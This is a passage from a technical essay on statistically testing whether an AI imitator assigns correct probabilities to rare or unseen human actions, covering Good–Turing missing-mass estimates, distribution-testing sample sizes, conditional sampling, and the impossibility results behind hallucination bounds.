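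If q equals p, the total probability the imitator gives to actions outside the record will match the Good–Turing estimate, apart from sampling error. An imitator that gives them 9 percent spreads its behaviour too widely, perhaps because its operator raised the temperature, while one that gives them 1 percent is too repetitive, which truncation can cause. The difference between the total probabilities of these actions under q and p is also a lower bound on the total variation distance between q and p.

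The test should use a record that the imitator did not train on. An imitator could repeat a random decision from its 100,000 training demonstrations 96 percent of the time and otherwise produce random nonsense. Tested on its own training record, it puts exactly 4 percent of its probability on decisions absent from the record, and passes. On a fresh record of the same size, about 4 percent of the decisions it repeats are also absent, so the probability it puts on absent decisions rises to nearly 8 percent.

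Even with a fresh record, the comparison cannot show which unseen actions have the wrong probability. For example, LeBrun and colleagues found opposite errors on genuine and altered sentences, which could cancel in the total because nearly all of those sentences would be absent from a human record. The total does limit the probability q gives to spurious actions. Because these actions never appear in an accurate human record, their combined probability cannot exceed the total probability q gives to actions outside it. But a limit of 4 percent is 400 times the spurious probability in example (b).

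Actions that occur exactly twice provide a more specific check. Suppose there are 1,500 of them, which account for 3,000 of the 100,000 decisions. Hiding any one of those 3,000 decisions leaves its action with one occurrence in the rest of the record, so the estimated total human probability of the actions seen once is 3,000/100,000, or 3 percent. The 4,000 actions seen once make up 4 percent of the record, so their raw frequencies are too high by a third. The imitator's probabilities for these 4,000 actions should add up to about 3 percent. If the total is much lower, the imitator underestimates the probability of rare human actions.

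A tester can also estimate how thinly people spread their unseen actions. Favaro and Naulet study a related problem in forensics, where a suspect's DNA matches a crime sample but the profile is missing from the reference database. The strength of that evidence depends on the sum of p(a)² over unseen profiles, as well as on the missing mass. Their estimates imply that when a person does something outside the example record, the action has an average probability of

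2 × 1,500 / (100,000 × 4,000) = 7.5 in a million

The tester can sample the imitator's actions outside the record and average their values of q. An average of 1 in a billion would mean that the imitator spreads its 4 percent over far more actions than people do, many of them probably spurious. The tester would still miss a small amount of nonsense, because nonsense that made up 1/400 of the imitator's probability outside the record would lower the average by only about 0.25 percent.

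### How precise the estimate is

Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, derive the mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate. For large n it is approximately

(1/n) × [2D/n + (S/n)(1 − S/n)]

where S is the expected number of actions seen once and D the expected number seen twice. They also show that the error is at most about 0.62/n for any distribution, and that no estimator can guarantee less than about 0.25/n. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala combine older results into a stricter guarantee, an interval that contains the missing mass at least 95 percent of the time for any distribution.

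| Margin of error with 100,000 decisions | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two standard errors, example record (S = 4,000, D = 1,500) | 0.17 |
| Two standard errors, least favourable distribution | 0.5 |
| The same, lower limit for any estimator | 0.32 |
| Guaranteed 95 percent interval, any distribution | 1.6 |

Half a percentage point is 5,000 in a million, so the harmful action in example (a), at 1 in a million, has no visible effect on the comparison. The spurious actions in example (b) add 1 in 10,000 to the imitator's total. Detecting that excess could take about 250 million human decisions in the least favourable case, but far fewer if people rarely do anything new. For example, if 60 actions are seen once and 20 are seen twice among 200,000 decisions, the missing mass is about 3 in 10,000 and two standard errors are 1 in 10,000, which is just small enough to detect the excess.

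Another approach is to collect so much data that hardly anything remains unseen. Mourtada (2026), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, proves a new upper bound on the missing mass whose allowance for bad luck shrinks as 1/n, compared with 1/√n in an older bound that holds for every distribution. To be 95 percent confident that the missing mass is below 1 in a million, a tester needs about 12 trillion decisions with the older bound and about 45 billion with the new one. In both cases, the expected missing mass must also be low enough, which depends on the unknown p. The new bound doesn't help with small records because its constants are very large. At 100,000 decisions, its allowance for bad luck is about 34 percentage points, compared with 0.55 percentage points for the older bound.

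### Why no estimator works for every distribution

These margins are absolute errors, but tail fidelity depends on relative error. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, prove that no estimator can learn the missing mass to within a small relative error for every distribution, however much data it has. Their proof uses pairs of distributions that can produce the same record but have different missing masses. The simplest case, retold here as two offices that respond to complaints, needs a record of only 13 decisions.

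| Response | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 8/16 | 8/16 |
| Phone call | 1/16 | 3/16 |
| Visit | 3/16 | 1/16 |
| All rarer responses | 4/16 | 4/16 |
| Missing mass if the record has only emails and calls | 7/16 | 5/16 |

Either office can produce a record with only emails and calls, though office B is more likely to. Given that record, an estimator has to return the same answer for both offices. Their missing masses are in the ratio 7 to 5, so the answer will be off by at least a sixth of the true value in one of them.

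A larger record would show whether calls or visits are more common, but the rarer responses follow the same pattern. Half of their total probability belongs to a second pair, split 1 to 3 in an unknown order, half of the remainder belongs to a third pair, and so on without end. However large the record grows, some pair is rare enough that the record may contain few or no examples of it. For any given estimator, Mossel and Ohannessian can choose the order within each pair so that the estimator keeps failing as the record doubles in size. Even an estimator designed for this family of distributions does no better.

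The failures in this proof may be rare, since the ambiguous record is only guaranteed to occur with a probability of 2 in 10,000. Favaro and Naulet prove a stronger result for records of a fixed size. For any estimator and any relative error below 100 percent, some distribution makes the estimator exceed that error with a probability arbitrarily close to one. For example, suppose people almost always take the same action and do something else either once in a billion decisions or once in a trillion. A record of 100,000 decisions will almost certainly look identical in both cases, although the missing masses differ by a factor of 1,000.

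Heavy tails make the problem easier. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probabilities of its rarer outcomes fall slowly, for instance as a power of their rank, so that many rare outcomes together have a substantial probability. The number of actions seen once then keeps growing with the record, and its relative error shrinks. In a light-tailed distribution where each action is half as likely as the one before, the expected number of actions seen once stays near 1.4 however large the record is, so the estimate depends on one or two sightings and cannot be precise. More generally, Mossel and Ohannessian report that the Good–Turing estimate converges in relative error whenever the expected number of actions seen once grows without limit.

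Language often has a heavy tail, which is why Good–Turing estimates were useful in language models that predicted each word by counting short sequences. The example record also has many rare actions, with 4,000 seen only once, so the standard error is only about 2 percent of the estimate.

Unseen harmful actions may have a much lower total probability. For example, 3,998 of those 4,000 actions might be harmless variations in wording and two might be harmful. A tester can apply the Good–Turing estimate to harmful actions alone, which gives a total of 2 in 100,000 for the unseen ones. But an estimate based on two sightings is no more precise for this total than it would be for the rate of a single named action.

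A tester can estimate the probabilities of actions never observed by making stronger assumptions about the shape of the tail. If the tester knows that each action is less likely than the one before by some constant factor, they can estimate that factor from the common actions and extrapolate to the unseen ones. Mossel and Ohannessian prove that this works even though the tail is light. They also extend their impossibility result to continuous quantities, such as the chance that a driver's next swerve will be sharper than any on record. In both cases, the tester cannot confirm from the data that the assumed shape continues beyond the largest or rarest observation.

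### Records in which decisions depend on each other

The leave-one-out argument assumes that the hidden decision is independent of the others, but people tend to repeat what they have just done. Suppose a worker repeats the previous action 90 percent of the time and otherwise picks at random from ten million equally likely actions. A record of 100,000 decisions then contains about 10,000 different actions, and the missing mass is 99.9 percent. For an action to occur only once, the worker must switch to it and then immediately switch away, which happens in about 1 percent of decisions. The Good–Turing estimate is therefore about 1 percent, and an imitator with the correct long-run probabilities would appear to give unseen actions far too much probability.

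Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, correct this by leaving out each decision's neighbours as well as the decision itself. Their estimator checks whether the same action appears anywhere in the record beyond a chosen distance from the decision. That distance has to be longer than the sequence's mixing time, which is roughly how long an action keeps affecting later ones. They prove that the mean squared error is of the order of the mixing time divided by n, apart from a logarithmic factor, and that no estimator can do much better. In simulations and on natural text, their estimator could be much more accurate than the ordinary one.

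If habits take 100 decisions to fade, 100,000 decisions give roughly as much information as 1,000 independent ones, and a margin of half a percentage point grows to about five points. The tester may not know how long habits last. Pananjady and colleagues suggest a way to use the data to choose the distance, but their guarantee does not cover a distance chosen this way.

Some differences between people never fade, such as the grudge in the earlier example. No distance within one person's record is then long enough, but a tester can leave out all of that person's decisions. The estimate becomes the share of decisions in which someone does something nobody else in the record does. It applies to a decision by a new person, and its precision depends mainly on the number of people.

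### Why calibrated models produce false statements

So far, we have counted an imitator as successful if it gives the right probability to actions outside the record. Kalai and Vempala show that for some kinds of statement, a language model that meets this standard must produce many falsehoods. They consider arbitrary facts that no rule can predict, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. Their model is calibrated, meaning that if we take all the statements to which it gives a certain probability, their true probabilities average to that number.

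A calibrated model has to give unseen statements about as much total probability as people do, which is roughly the Good–Turing estimate. But the training data offers no clue about which unseen lunches really happened, and the false possibilities vastly outnumber the true ones. Nearly all of the model's probability on unseen statements therefore falls on false ones. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, the following holds with at least 99 percent probability:

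rate of false statements ≥ Good–Turing estimate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

If the example record consisted of such facts, the last term would be 2.2 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model would make false statements at least 1.8 percent of the time, provided possible falsehoods greatly outnumber facts. The general bound cannot be much higher, because Kalai and Vempala also construct a nearly calibrated model whose rate of false statements is no higher than the Good–Turing estimate.

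The formula gives only a lower bound on a model's error rate, so it does not predict the actual rate. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) describes attempts to treat it as an equation, but the coefficients varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data. Miscalibration also depends on the true distribution, which is often unknown.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that respond to prompts and can answer "I don't know". If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a model to get at least 20 percent of birthday facts wrong after its initial training. They derive this bound by comparing generation with a yes-or-no task, in which a classifier separates valid statements from an equal number of random errors. Any language model can serve as the classifier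 by accepting statements to which it assigns a probability above a threshold. The model's error rate when generating is then at least twice its error rate as a classifier, apart from small corrections. The classifier can be accurate on spelling, which follows patterns, so the bound there is close to zero, but birthdays have no pattern to learn.

A model can avoid the bound by giving up calibration, for instance by only repeating its training data or always answering "I don't know". Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define a model's innovation rate as the probability it assigns to statements outside its training data. They show that, under similar assumptions, a model with a nonzero innovation rate will also produce false statements with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated, and that a larger training set does not change this.

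### When the argument applies to actions

In the mathematics, a "fact" is anything the source produces with positive probability, and a "hallucination" is anything else the model produces. These definitions don't require statements to be true or false in the ordinary sense, so they also apply to human actions, where a hallucination is exactly a spurious action.

Two assumptions then matter most. The first is that impossible actions greatly outnumber possible ones, which is plausible for long strings of text or for a robot arm with 256⁷ commands at every step. The second is that the record contains no clue about which unseen actions people might take, which is false for most behaviour. If drivers have steered at 10 degrees and at 12, some driver will eventually steer at 11. An imitator can learn such patterns, so it may put 4 percent of its probability on unseen actions even if none of them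 is spurious.

The assumption is much more realistic when an action contains an arbitrary detail, such as a name, a password or an account number. Suppose office staff send 4 percent of their emails to addresses that are not in the record. An assistant that imitates them without access to a directory will also use new addresses about 4 percent of the time, and most of those addresses will not exist. Imitating more staff would help only to the extent that the new records contained the missing addresses.

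The argument cannot establish very small rates of spurious actions, because its error term, 7/√n, falls to 1 in 10,000 only when the record has about 5 billion decisions. It also does not distinguish harmful spurious actions from harmless ones. An email to an address that does not exist may bounce, while a payment to an invented account number could reach a stranger.

Developers can prevent many of these errors by having the assistant look up the address or ask a person when it has no record of one. The assistant will then use unfamiliar addresses less often than people do, and its probability outside the record will be below the Good–Turing estimate. A low figure can therefore result from a deliberate safety measure.

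## Testing whole distributions, and how many samples it takes

Comparing only the missing mass can hide errors that cancel in the total. Distribution testing, a field that spans statistics and computer science, avoids this by comparing p and q on all actions at once. The number of samples needed depends mainly on k, the number of possible actions in the context.

In identity testing, the tester knows the imitator's distribution q exactly and has a sample of human decisions from p. The test must pass the imitator if q = p and fail it if the total variation distance between them is at least ε, each with probability at least 2/3. Repeating the test and taking the majority verdict makes mistakes much rarer. In closeness testing, the tester has only samples from both distributions. Both tests may return either verdict when the distance is between zero and ε. *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly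 Testable?* (Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright, 2017) also studies tolerant testing, where the test must pass every imitator within some distance of p smaller than ε.

### Counting coincidences

Testing whether the human distribution differs from q can take far fewer samples than estimating every action's human probability, because a test doesn't have to find where the distributions differ. Learning a distribution to within ε takes about k/ε² samples, according to Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013) in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*.

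Suppose the imitator picks uniformly among a million actions, while people pick uniformly among half of them, and nobody knows which half. A record of 5,000 human decisions gives almost no information about any single action, but it contains about 12.5 million pairs of decisions. If people behaved like the imitator, about 12.5 of those pairs would match, meaning that both decisions chose the same action. Because people use only half the actions, about 25 match. The standard deviations are 3.5 and 5, so the tester can usually tell the two cases apart. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of decisions, so matches start to appear at about √k decisions, where k is the number of possible actions.

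*Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (Batu, Fortnow and colleagues, 2010) extended this idea to any two distributions. Two human decisions match with probability Σp(a)², two imitator decisions with probability Σq(a)², and a human decision and an imitator decision with probability Σp(a)q(a). Adding the first two and subtracting twice the third gives Σ(p(a) − q(a))², which is zero only if p and q are equal.

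Squaring makes differences between rare actions almost disappear, so Chan and colleagues divide each action's term by its count. If action a occurs X times in the human sample and Y times in an equally large imitator sample, their statistic is

Z = Σ [(X − Y)² − X − Y] / (X + Y), summed over all actions that occur.

When p(a) = q(a), each occurrence of a is equally likely to fall in either sample, like a fair coin toss. The squared difference between heads and tails in j tosses averages j, so the term for a averages zero. An action that occurs twice in total adds 1 to Z if both occurrences are in the same sample and subtracts 1 if they are split. An action that occurs only once across both samples adds zero, so it doesn't affect the test's result.

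For identity testing, Daskalakis and colleagues use a similar statistic whose average is proportional to the chi-squared divergence, Σ(p(a) − q(a))²/q(a). The harmful action in example (a) adds about one millionth to this sum. If the two probabilities were swapped, so that the imitator underestimated the action by a factor of 100, it would add 100 times as much. The statistic is therefore much less sensitive to overestimates, the more dangerous kind of error. Their tester also leaves out actions for which q(a) is below ε²/(100k), and checks only that people don't take them too often in total.

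### The optimal sample sizes

For the first two tasks below, the proven upper and lower bounds on the number of samples needed match up to constant factors. The tolerant figure applies when ε and the tolerance are fixed. The last column is for 20-token replies from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, such replies.

| Task | Samples needed | 20-token replies, ignoring ε |
|---|---|---|
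| Identity testing | √k/ε² | 10⁴⁷ |
| Closeness testing | the larger of k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and √k/ε² | 5 × 10⁶² |
| Tolerant testing, either kind | k/log k | 4 × 10⁹¹ |
| Learning the distribution | k/ε² | 10⁹⁴ |

If eight billion people had each written one reply per second since the Big Bang, the record would hold about 3.5 × 10²⁷ replies. Even the cheapest of these tests would need more than 10¹⁹ times as many. The formulas also omit constant factors, which can be large. (One proof by Daskalakis and colleagues sets a constant to 10¹⁰ for convenience.)

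Extra samples from the imitator can replace some human ones, but only up to a point. *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2020) shows that with k possible actions and K imitator samples (K at most k), the test needs about k/(√K × ε²) human samples. With a million possible actions, and again ignoring ε and constants, 10,000 imitator samples require 10,000 human ones, while a million imitator samples require only 1,000. Beyond that, more imitator samples don't help, because the tester already knows the imitator's distribution q well enough for identity testing.

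### Why a realistic test has to be tolerant

No trained imitator matches p exactly. A test that is only required to pass a perfect imitator may fail every real one, and this becomes more likely as the human record grows. Daskalakis and colleagues give the example of insect sizes, which a normal distribution may describe well even though it gives some probability to impossible negative sizes. A useful test should pass such a model, so it must be designed to tolerate a small amount of spurious probability.

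This tolerance raises the number of samples needed from √k to about k/log k. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (2021) shows how the number changes between these extremes. If the test must pass imitators within ε₁ of p and fail those at least ε₂ away, the number of samples depends on ε₁/ε₂², not on ε₁/ε₂ as one might expect. Standard identity tests already allow a tolerance of ε₂/√k without extra samples. With a million actions and ε₂ = 0.1, that is 1 in 10,000, the same as the error in example (b). With 10⁹⁴ actions, it is about 10⁻⁴⁸, and no imitator will be that accurate.

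Identity testing needs no extra samples if the tolerance is measured in chi-squared divergence. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that about √k/ε² samples are enough to pass every imitator whose chi-squared divergence is at most ε²/4 and fail every imitator at a total variation distance of ε. But that divergence is small only if the imitator's probabilities are almost never far below people's, and LeBrun and colleagues found that language models underestimate rare sentences most. If the tolerance is in KL(people‖imitator) instead, the number of samples needed goes back up to about k/log k. Closeness testing needs that many even with chi-squared tolerance.

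### What a pass leaves open

If the imitator correctly passes a test with ε = 0.01, every event's probability differs by less than 0.01 between p and q. When the imitator assigns an event probability 0.005, the human probability could be anything from zero to just under 0.015. Passing therefore puts no upper limit on the overestimation ratio of any event with q below ε. The imitator could put almost 1 percent of its probability on spurious actions, nearly 100 times as much as in example (b).

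The number of samples needed grows quickly as ε shrinks. Detecting the error in example (b) requires an ε of 1 in 10,000. Even for actions of a single token, identity testing would then take about 22 billion human decisions in one context. A tester who could describe the spurious actions with a rule would need only 30,000 decisions, by the rule of three.

These sample sizes are for the hardest distributions to test at a given total variation distance. Other errors at the same distance can be much easier to detect, so the distance is also a poor guide to how hard an error is to find. The coin-calling imitator and the one in example (a) are both at a distance of 0.00000099 from people. Detecting the coin's bias takes on the order of a trillion calls because chance variation hides it, but three million decisions without a deletion are enough to reject the rate in example (a).

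### No finite sample tests KL divergence

One might instead test KL(imitator‖people), which is infinite in example (b). Daskalakis and colleagues prove that no finite number of samples is enough to test identity in KL. Their proof uses distributions over two outcomes. The known distribution never produces the second outcome, while the unknown one either never produces it or does so with a tiny probability δ. This corresponds to an imitator that may be omitting something people do. The proof also works in the other direction, for an imitator that may be doing something people never do.

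Suppose the imitator takes a stray action with probability δ, and people take it either with probability δ or never. The test must pass the imitator in the first case, because q = p, and fail it in the second, because KL(imitator‖people) is infinite.

If people never take the action, no human record contains it. The test must therefore return "fail" at least 2/3 of the time when the record lacks the action. But if people take the action with probability δ, a record of n decisions still lacks it with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ, which is at least 1 − nδ. The test then fails a perfect imitator with a probability of at least (2/3) × (1 − nδ). Since this may be at most 1/3,

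n ≥ 1/(2δ)

For a stray probability of 1 in a million, this means at least 500,000 decisions. However large the record is, every test fails when δ is small enough, just as there are distributions for which every estimator of the missing mass fails.

### Assuming a minimum probability

The original proof no longer works if the imitator gives every action at least some probability η, as a softmax does. *Complexity of High-Dimensional Identity Testing with Coordinate Conditional Sampling* (Blanca, Chen and colleagues, 2022) shows that a tester can then detect a KL(people‖imitator) of ε with at most about 1/(ε√η) samples. With η = 2 in a trillion and ε = 0.0001 nats, the value in example (b), that is about 7 billion human decisions. Truncation removes this option because it sets some probabilities to zero. Spurious actions also barely affect KL in this direction.

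Testing the other direction requires assuming a minimum probability for any action people take. Suppose people take each action either never or at least once in a million decisions. Then they can take at most a million different actions, and a record of 17 million decisions has a 95 percent chance of containing all of them. Any action absent from the record would then be spurious. This conclusion depends entirely on the assumption, which the human rate in example (a) violates.

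### Concentrated distributions and limited dependence

Using the imitator's own probabilities can greatly reduce the number of decisions a test needs. Suppose q puts 99.99 percent of its probability on 1,000 replies in some context. The tester can treat all other replies as a single action called "other", which reduces k from 10⁹⁴ to 1,001. Merging them can hide a distance of at most 0.0001, so a test at ε = 0.01 needs roughly 320,000 decisions, up to a constant. Valiant and Valiant developed a general version of this approach, called instance-optimal testing, in which the number of decisions needed depends on the particular q. It requires no assumption about people, and the tester can check how concentrated q is. But "other" contains the imitator's rare replies, so the tester can no longer tell them apart.

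Testing also takes fewer samples if we assume that each part of an action depends directly on only a few other parts. Daskalakis and Pan studied Bayesian networks, which represent such dependencies as a graph. Daskalakis and colleagues explain that if two networks differ overall, they must also differ detectably on some small group of variables. The tester can therefore check small groups, and the number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables instead of exponentially.

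If each token depended only on the two before it, testing groups of three would be enough. There are 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible groups of three tokens, but the square root of that is about 11 million, rather than 10⁴⁷. This assumption has to hold for people as well as the imitator. It is false for language, since a verb may depend on a subject ten words earlier. A test on groups that are too small can miss serious errors. For example, checking each joint separately would pass the robot arm that turns its joints in opposite directions and hits the obstacle.

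### Sampling from a chosen set of actions

Conditional sampling relies on better access to the distributions instead of assumptions about them. The tester names a set of actions and receives a random draw from p restricted to that set. Suppose people take one action once in 100 million decisions and another once in 10 million. In ordinary data, one or the other appears about once in 9 million decisions. When the tester restricts the draw to this pair, every draw is one of them and the rarer appears about once in 11 draws, so the ratio of their probabilities is as easy to estimate as the bias of a coin.

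With this access, identity testing takes about 1/ε² draws for any k. For closeness testing, the number of draws depends on k only through log log k, which is about 8 for 20-token replies. Both figures assume the tester can choose each set after seeing earlier answers. *Tight Bounds for Equivalence Testing with Non-Adaptive Conditional Samples* (Kamath, 2026) proves that closeness testing takes about log k/ε² draws, apart from smaller factors, if the tester must choose all sets in advance. The previous best method needed about (log k)¹²/ε². Kamath's algorithm tests for relative differences within each set, which helps with improbable actions, but its final guarantee is still in total variation.

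Even with this access, some rare probabilities can still take many draws to estimate. *Optimal mass estimation in the conditional sampling model* (Adar, Fischer and Levi, 2025) gives a method for estimating an action's probability to within a factor of 1 ± ε, except for the least likely actions, whose total probability is at most c. The paper's limit on the number of draws contains a term of about 1/(ε²c). If example (a) is treated as having two outcomes, c would have to be below 1 in 100 million for the guarantee to cover the harmful action, which would require more than 100 million draws.

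The main obstacle with people is that nobody can restrict their behaviour to an arbitrary set of actions without changing it. A tester could offer someone a choice between two rare actions, but forcing the choice changes the context. The tester could instead observe ordinary decisions and discard those outside the set, which gives valid draws but doesn't reduce the amount of data needed.

### Asking people to continue from a prefix

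People can continue something that someone else has started, such as a half-written email. This gives the tester a limited form of conditional sampling, restricted to actions that begin with a chosen prefix. Adar, Fischer and Levi (2024) use it for closeness testing in *Improved Bounds for High-Dimensional Equivalence and Product Testing using Subcube Queries*. Their method draws a reply from one distribution, cuts it at a random position and compares what comes next under both distributions. It takes a few samples for each of many prefixes and many samples for each of a few, since the difference may be large in a few places or small everywhere.

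The imitator can supply the prefixes, so people only have to supply the next token. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this takes about log₂(k)/ε² answers, or roughly 31,000 for 20-token replies at ε = 0.1. The corresponding figure for ordinary samples is 10⁴⁹.

Prefixes can also help with a single rare action. Suppose the harmful action in example (a) consists of ten tokens, and the human probability of each, given the ones before it, is about 0.16. The probability of the whole action is then about 1 in 100 million. The tester could estimate it to within a factor of two by having about 430 people continue from each of the ten prefixes, for a total of 4,300 answers. Counting whole actions would take 800 million decisions to reach the same precision. The method doesn't help if nine of the tokens are routine and people choose the tenth once in 100 million times.

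The general case takes more draws. *Tight simulation of a distribution using conditional samples* (Adar, 2025) proves that estimating the probability of a string of L bits to within a factor of 1 ± ε takes on the order of L²/ε² prefix draws. A 20-token reply is about 312 bits, so 10 percent accuracy would take about 10 million draws, ignoring constants. The guarantee covers strings that make up most of the probability, so it may leave out the rare ones. Such estimates, combined with the imitator's known probabilities, would also allow a tolerant test in total variation at ε = 0.1, with around a billion draws instead of 10⁹¹ or more.

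These figures hold only if the answers come from p. The correct probability for the tenth token is its probability among people who would have written the first nine themselves. If most of those people hold a grudge against their employer, ordinary volunteers will usually continue the reply harmlessly, and the tester's estimate of p will be too low. Volunteers may also take the prefix as a hint about what the researcher wants and finish the harmful action, which makes the estimate too high and can hide an overestimate by the imitator. If the imitator supplies a prefix that no person would write, there is no correct human continuation to compare with.

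### Filling in one blank

Blanca and colleagues study a more limited kind of access, in which the tester fixes every part of an action except one and draws the missing part. For people, this would be like filling in one missing word. They show that about L/ε such draws, together with some complete samples, can detect a KL(people‖imitator) of ε for actions with L parts. (The full cost also depends on the vocabulary and on the smallest probability that the imitator gives to any missing part.)

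Their method requires the imitator to satisfy approximate tensorization of entropy, which means that any large difference between p and q must also appear, on average, as differences in single parts when all the others are fixed. Strong dependence between parts can break this. Suppose people reach around an obstacle on the left and right equally often, while the imitator goes left 90 percent of the time. For both, if one joint turns left, the other must too. Comparing one joint at a time with the other fixed then shows no difference, even though the imitator goes left too often.

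*Sampling and Identity-Testing Without Approximate Tensorization of Entropy* (Gay, He and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to mixtures of a few distributions that each have the property, such as left-hand and right-hand movements. The extended method uses complete samples to check that the components occur in the right proportions. A tester would still have to know that the imitator's behaviour divides into a few such components, which is hard to establish for a language model.

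### Counting similar actions as close

Goldreich and Ron (2023), in *Testing Distributions of Huge Objects*, redefine the distance between distributions instead of changing the tester's access to them. Their distance is the least change needed to turn one distribution into the other, where probability moved between two strings is weighted by the fraction of positions at which the strings differ. The tester can then inspect a few positions in each string instead of reading all of it. If each distribution has at most m possible strings, closeness testing requires inspecting about m^(2/3)/ε³ positions in total.

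This suits objects such as DNA sequences, where a few differences may not matter. For actions, a small difference in wording can reverse the meaning. If people always write a certain 20-token reply and the imitator always changes one token, from "keep" to "delete", the total variation distance is 1, but the distance in this model is only 0.05. The measure also doesn't make rare actions more visible, because it is never larger than total variation.

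## Checking probabilities when each context occurs only once

Distribution tests need many human decisions in the same context, but real contexts rarely repeat. One person faces a particular email thread or minute of traffic once and takes one action. A record of a million decisions may therefore cover a million contexts, with one human action in each.

Suppose people choose between A and B. In one world, they choose at random in every context, with a 50 percent chance of each. In another, they always choose A in half of the contexts and always choose B in the other half, but nothing the tester can see distinguishes the halves. If each context occurs only once, the data look the same in both worlds, a patternless sequence with about as many As as Bs. An imitator that always gives each option 50 percent matches people exactly in the first world, but in the second it gives half its probability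 to an option that no person would choose in that context.

The same ambiguity affects rare actions. If people delete the backups once in 100 million decisions, they may do so with that probability in every context, or with certainty in one context out of 100 million. An imitator that gives the action a probability of 1 in 100 million everywhere has an overestimation ratio of 1 in the first case, but an infinite ratio in almost every context in the second.

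Chess research already faces this problem. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender et al., 2026) introduces Maia-3, a model that predicts which move a human player will make. Its accuracy levels off at around 50 percent for weaker players, and the paper hypothesizes that these players are simply inconsistent. When a position occurs only once, inconsistent play looks the same as play that depends on something the model can't see. Some of the apparent randomness was predictable. When a small version of the model received the previous seven positions as well as the current one, its accuracy rose from 54.0 to 55.4 percent, and the gain was largest at low ratings. Nobody can tell from positions that occur only once how much of the remaining variation is random.

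### What is impossible without assumptions

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves a theorem that makes this ambiguity precise. Suppose a procedure takes a human record and a new context, and returns an interval for the probability that a person would take a certain action there. Suppose also that, whatever the human distribution is, the interval contains the true probability at least 95 percent of the time, averaged over new contexts. If no context ever repeats, the interval must also contain the outcome itself (1 if the person takes the action, 0 if not) at least 95 percent of the time.

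This is because we can replace any world with one in which every outcome is settled in advance. For each context, we draw an action once with the true probability and have people always take the drawn action there. The record looks the same, but the true probability in each context is now 0 or 1, and the interval has to cover it in this world too. So if people really choose A half the time in every context, at least 90 percent of the intervals must stretch from 0 to 1, however much data we collect.

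For a rare action the outcome is almost always 0, so about 95 percent of the intervals must include 0. When an interval includes 0, the overestimation ratio in that context has no upper limit, and a tester can't show that the imitator is accurate there. Barber also proves that if the action has the same small probability t in every context, the intervals must be at least 10t wide on average.

A tester can still show that an imitator's probability for a rare action is too high in most contexts. If people take the action once in 100 million decisions on average, at most 5 percent of decisions can come from contexts where its probability is above 20 in 100 million, since otherwise the average would be higher. An imitator that gives the action a probability of 1 in a million (100 in 100 million) everywhere therefore overestimates it at least fivefold in at least 95 percent of decisions.

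Similar limits apply to estimating medians and predicting outcomes. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) concludes that, without assumptions, estimating a median that depends on context, such as how hard a typical driver would brake, is as difficult as predicting the next observation. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) concludes that predictions of the outcome can be right 95 percent of the time on average, but no useful method can guarantee this for each individual case without assumptions.

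A tester could instead mix human and imitator decisions and test whether, once the context is known, the action helps identify who produced it. This is a test of conditional independence. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) shows that when contexts vary continuously, a test that keeps its false-alarm rate within a limit for every distribution can't detect any particular difference at a rate above that limit. A tester who can calculate q has an advantage over this general case, because the hypothesis that p = q then specifies how often each action should occur.

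### Repeated and similar contexts

A few repeated contexts help. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, study n decisions spread over M equally likely contexts. They find that intervals can shrink as data accumulates if M is well below n², because some contexts then occur at least twice. Their method starts from a model's predictions, which could be q, and uses the repeated contexts to estimate how far off those predictions are. The achievable width is proportional to M^(1/4)/n^(1/2), even if the tester knows exactly how often each context arises. A million decisions over 100 million contexts contain about 5,000 pairs in the same context and give a width of about 0.1, apart from a constant. An interval that wide is useful for a choice between A and B but not for an action with a probability of 1 in a million.

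Testers usually get around this limit by assuming smoothness, that people behave similarly in similar contexts. They can then pool neighbouring contexts as if they were repetitions of one context. Barber notes that under a common version of this assumption, the typical error shrinks as n^(−1/(2+d)), where n is the number of decisions and d is the number of features that describe a context. With a million decisions, and ignoring constants, the error is about 0.03 for two features and 0.5 for twenty.

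Another option is to divide contexts into groups in which the probability is nearly constant. Barber calls the average difference between a context's probability and its group's rate the "blur". If the blur is small, counts within each group give good estimates, but nobody can verify this from one observation per context. For rare actions, the probabilities within a group must also be close in ratio. Two requests to free up disk space may look almost identical in the record, yet an employee who has just heard about layoffs may be 10,000 times as likely to respond by deleting the backups. The two probabilities could still differ by less than 1 in 1,000, which most smoothness assumptions would allow.

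### Comparing expected and observed counts

One test needs neither repetition nor smoothness. For each context in the human record, the tester calculates the probability that the imitator would take the action, then adds these up:

expected count = Σ q(action | xᵢ), summed over all recorded contexts

The tester then counts how often people took the action. If q = p in every context, the observed count will on average equal the expected count, however much the probability varies between contexts. The variance of the observed count is Σ q(1 − q), which for rare actions is almost the same as the expected count.

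Suppose the record contains 2 million replies to customers, and the imitator's probability of an insult averages 20 in a million. The expected number of insults is 40, with a standard deviation of about 6.3. If people insulted the customer only 12 times, the count is 4.4 standard deviations too low. If the imitator's probabilities were accurate, a count this low would occur about twice in 10 million tests. The overestimation ratio for the total is 40/12, or 3.3, and the exact confidence limits for a count of 12 put the ratio between 1.9 and 6.5.

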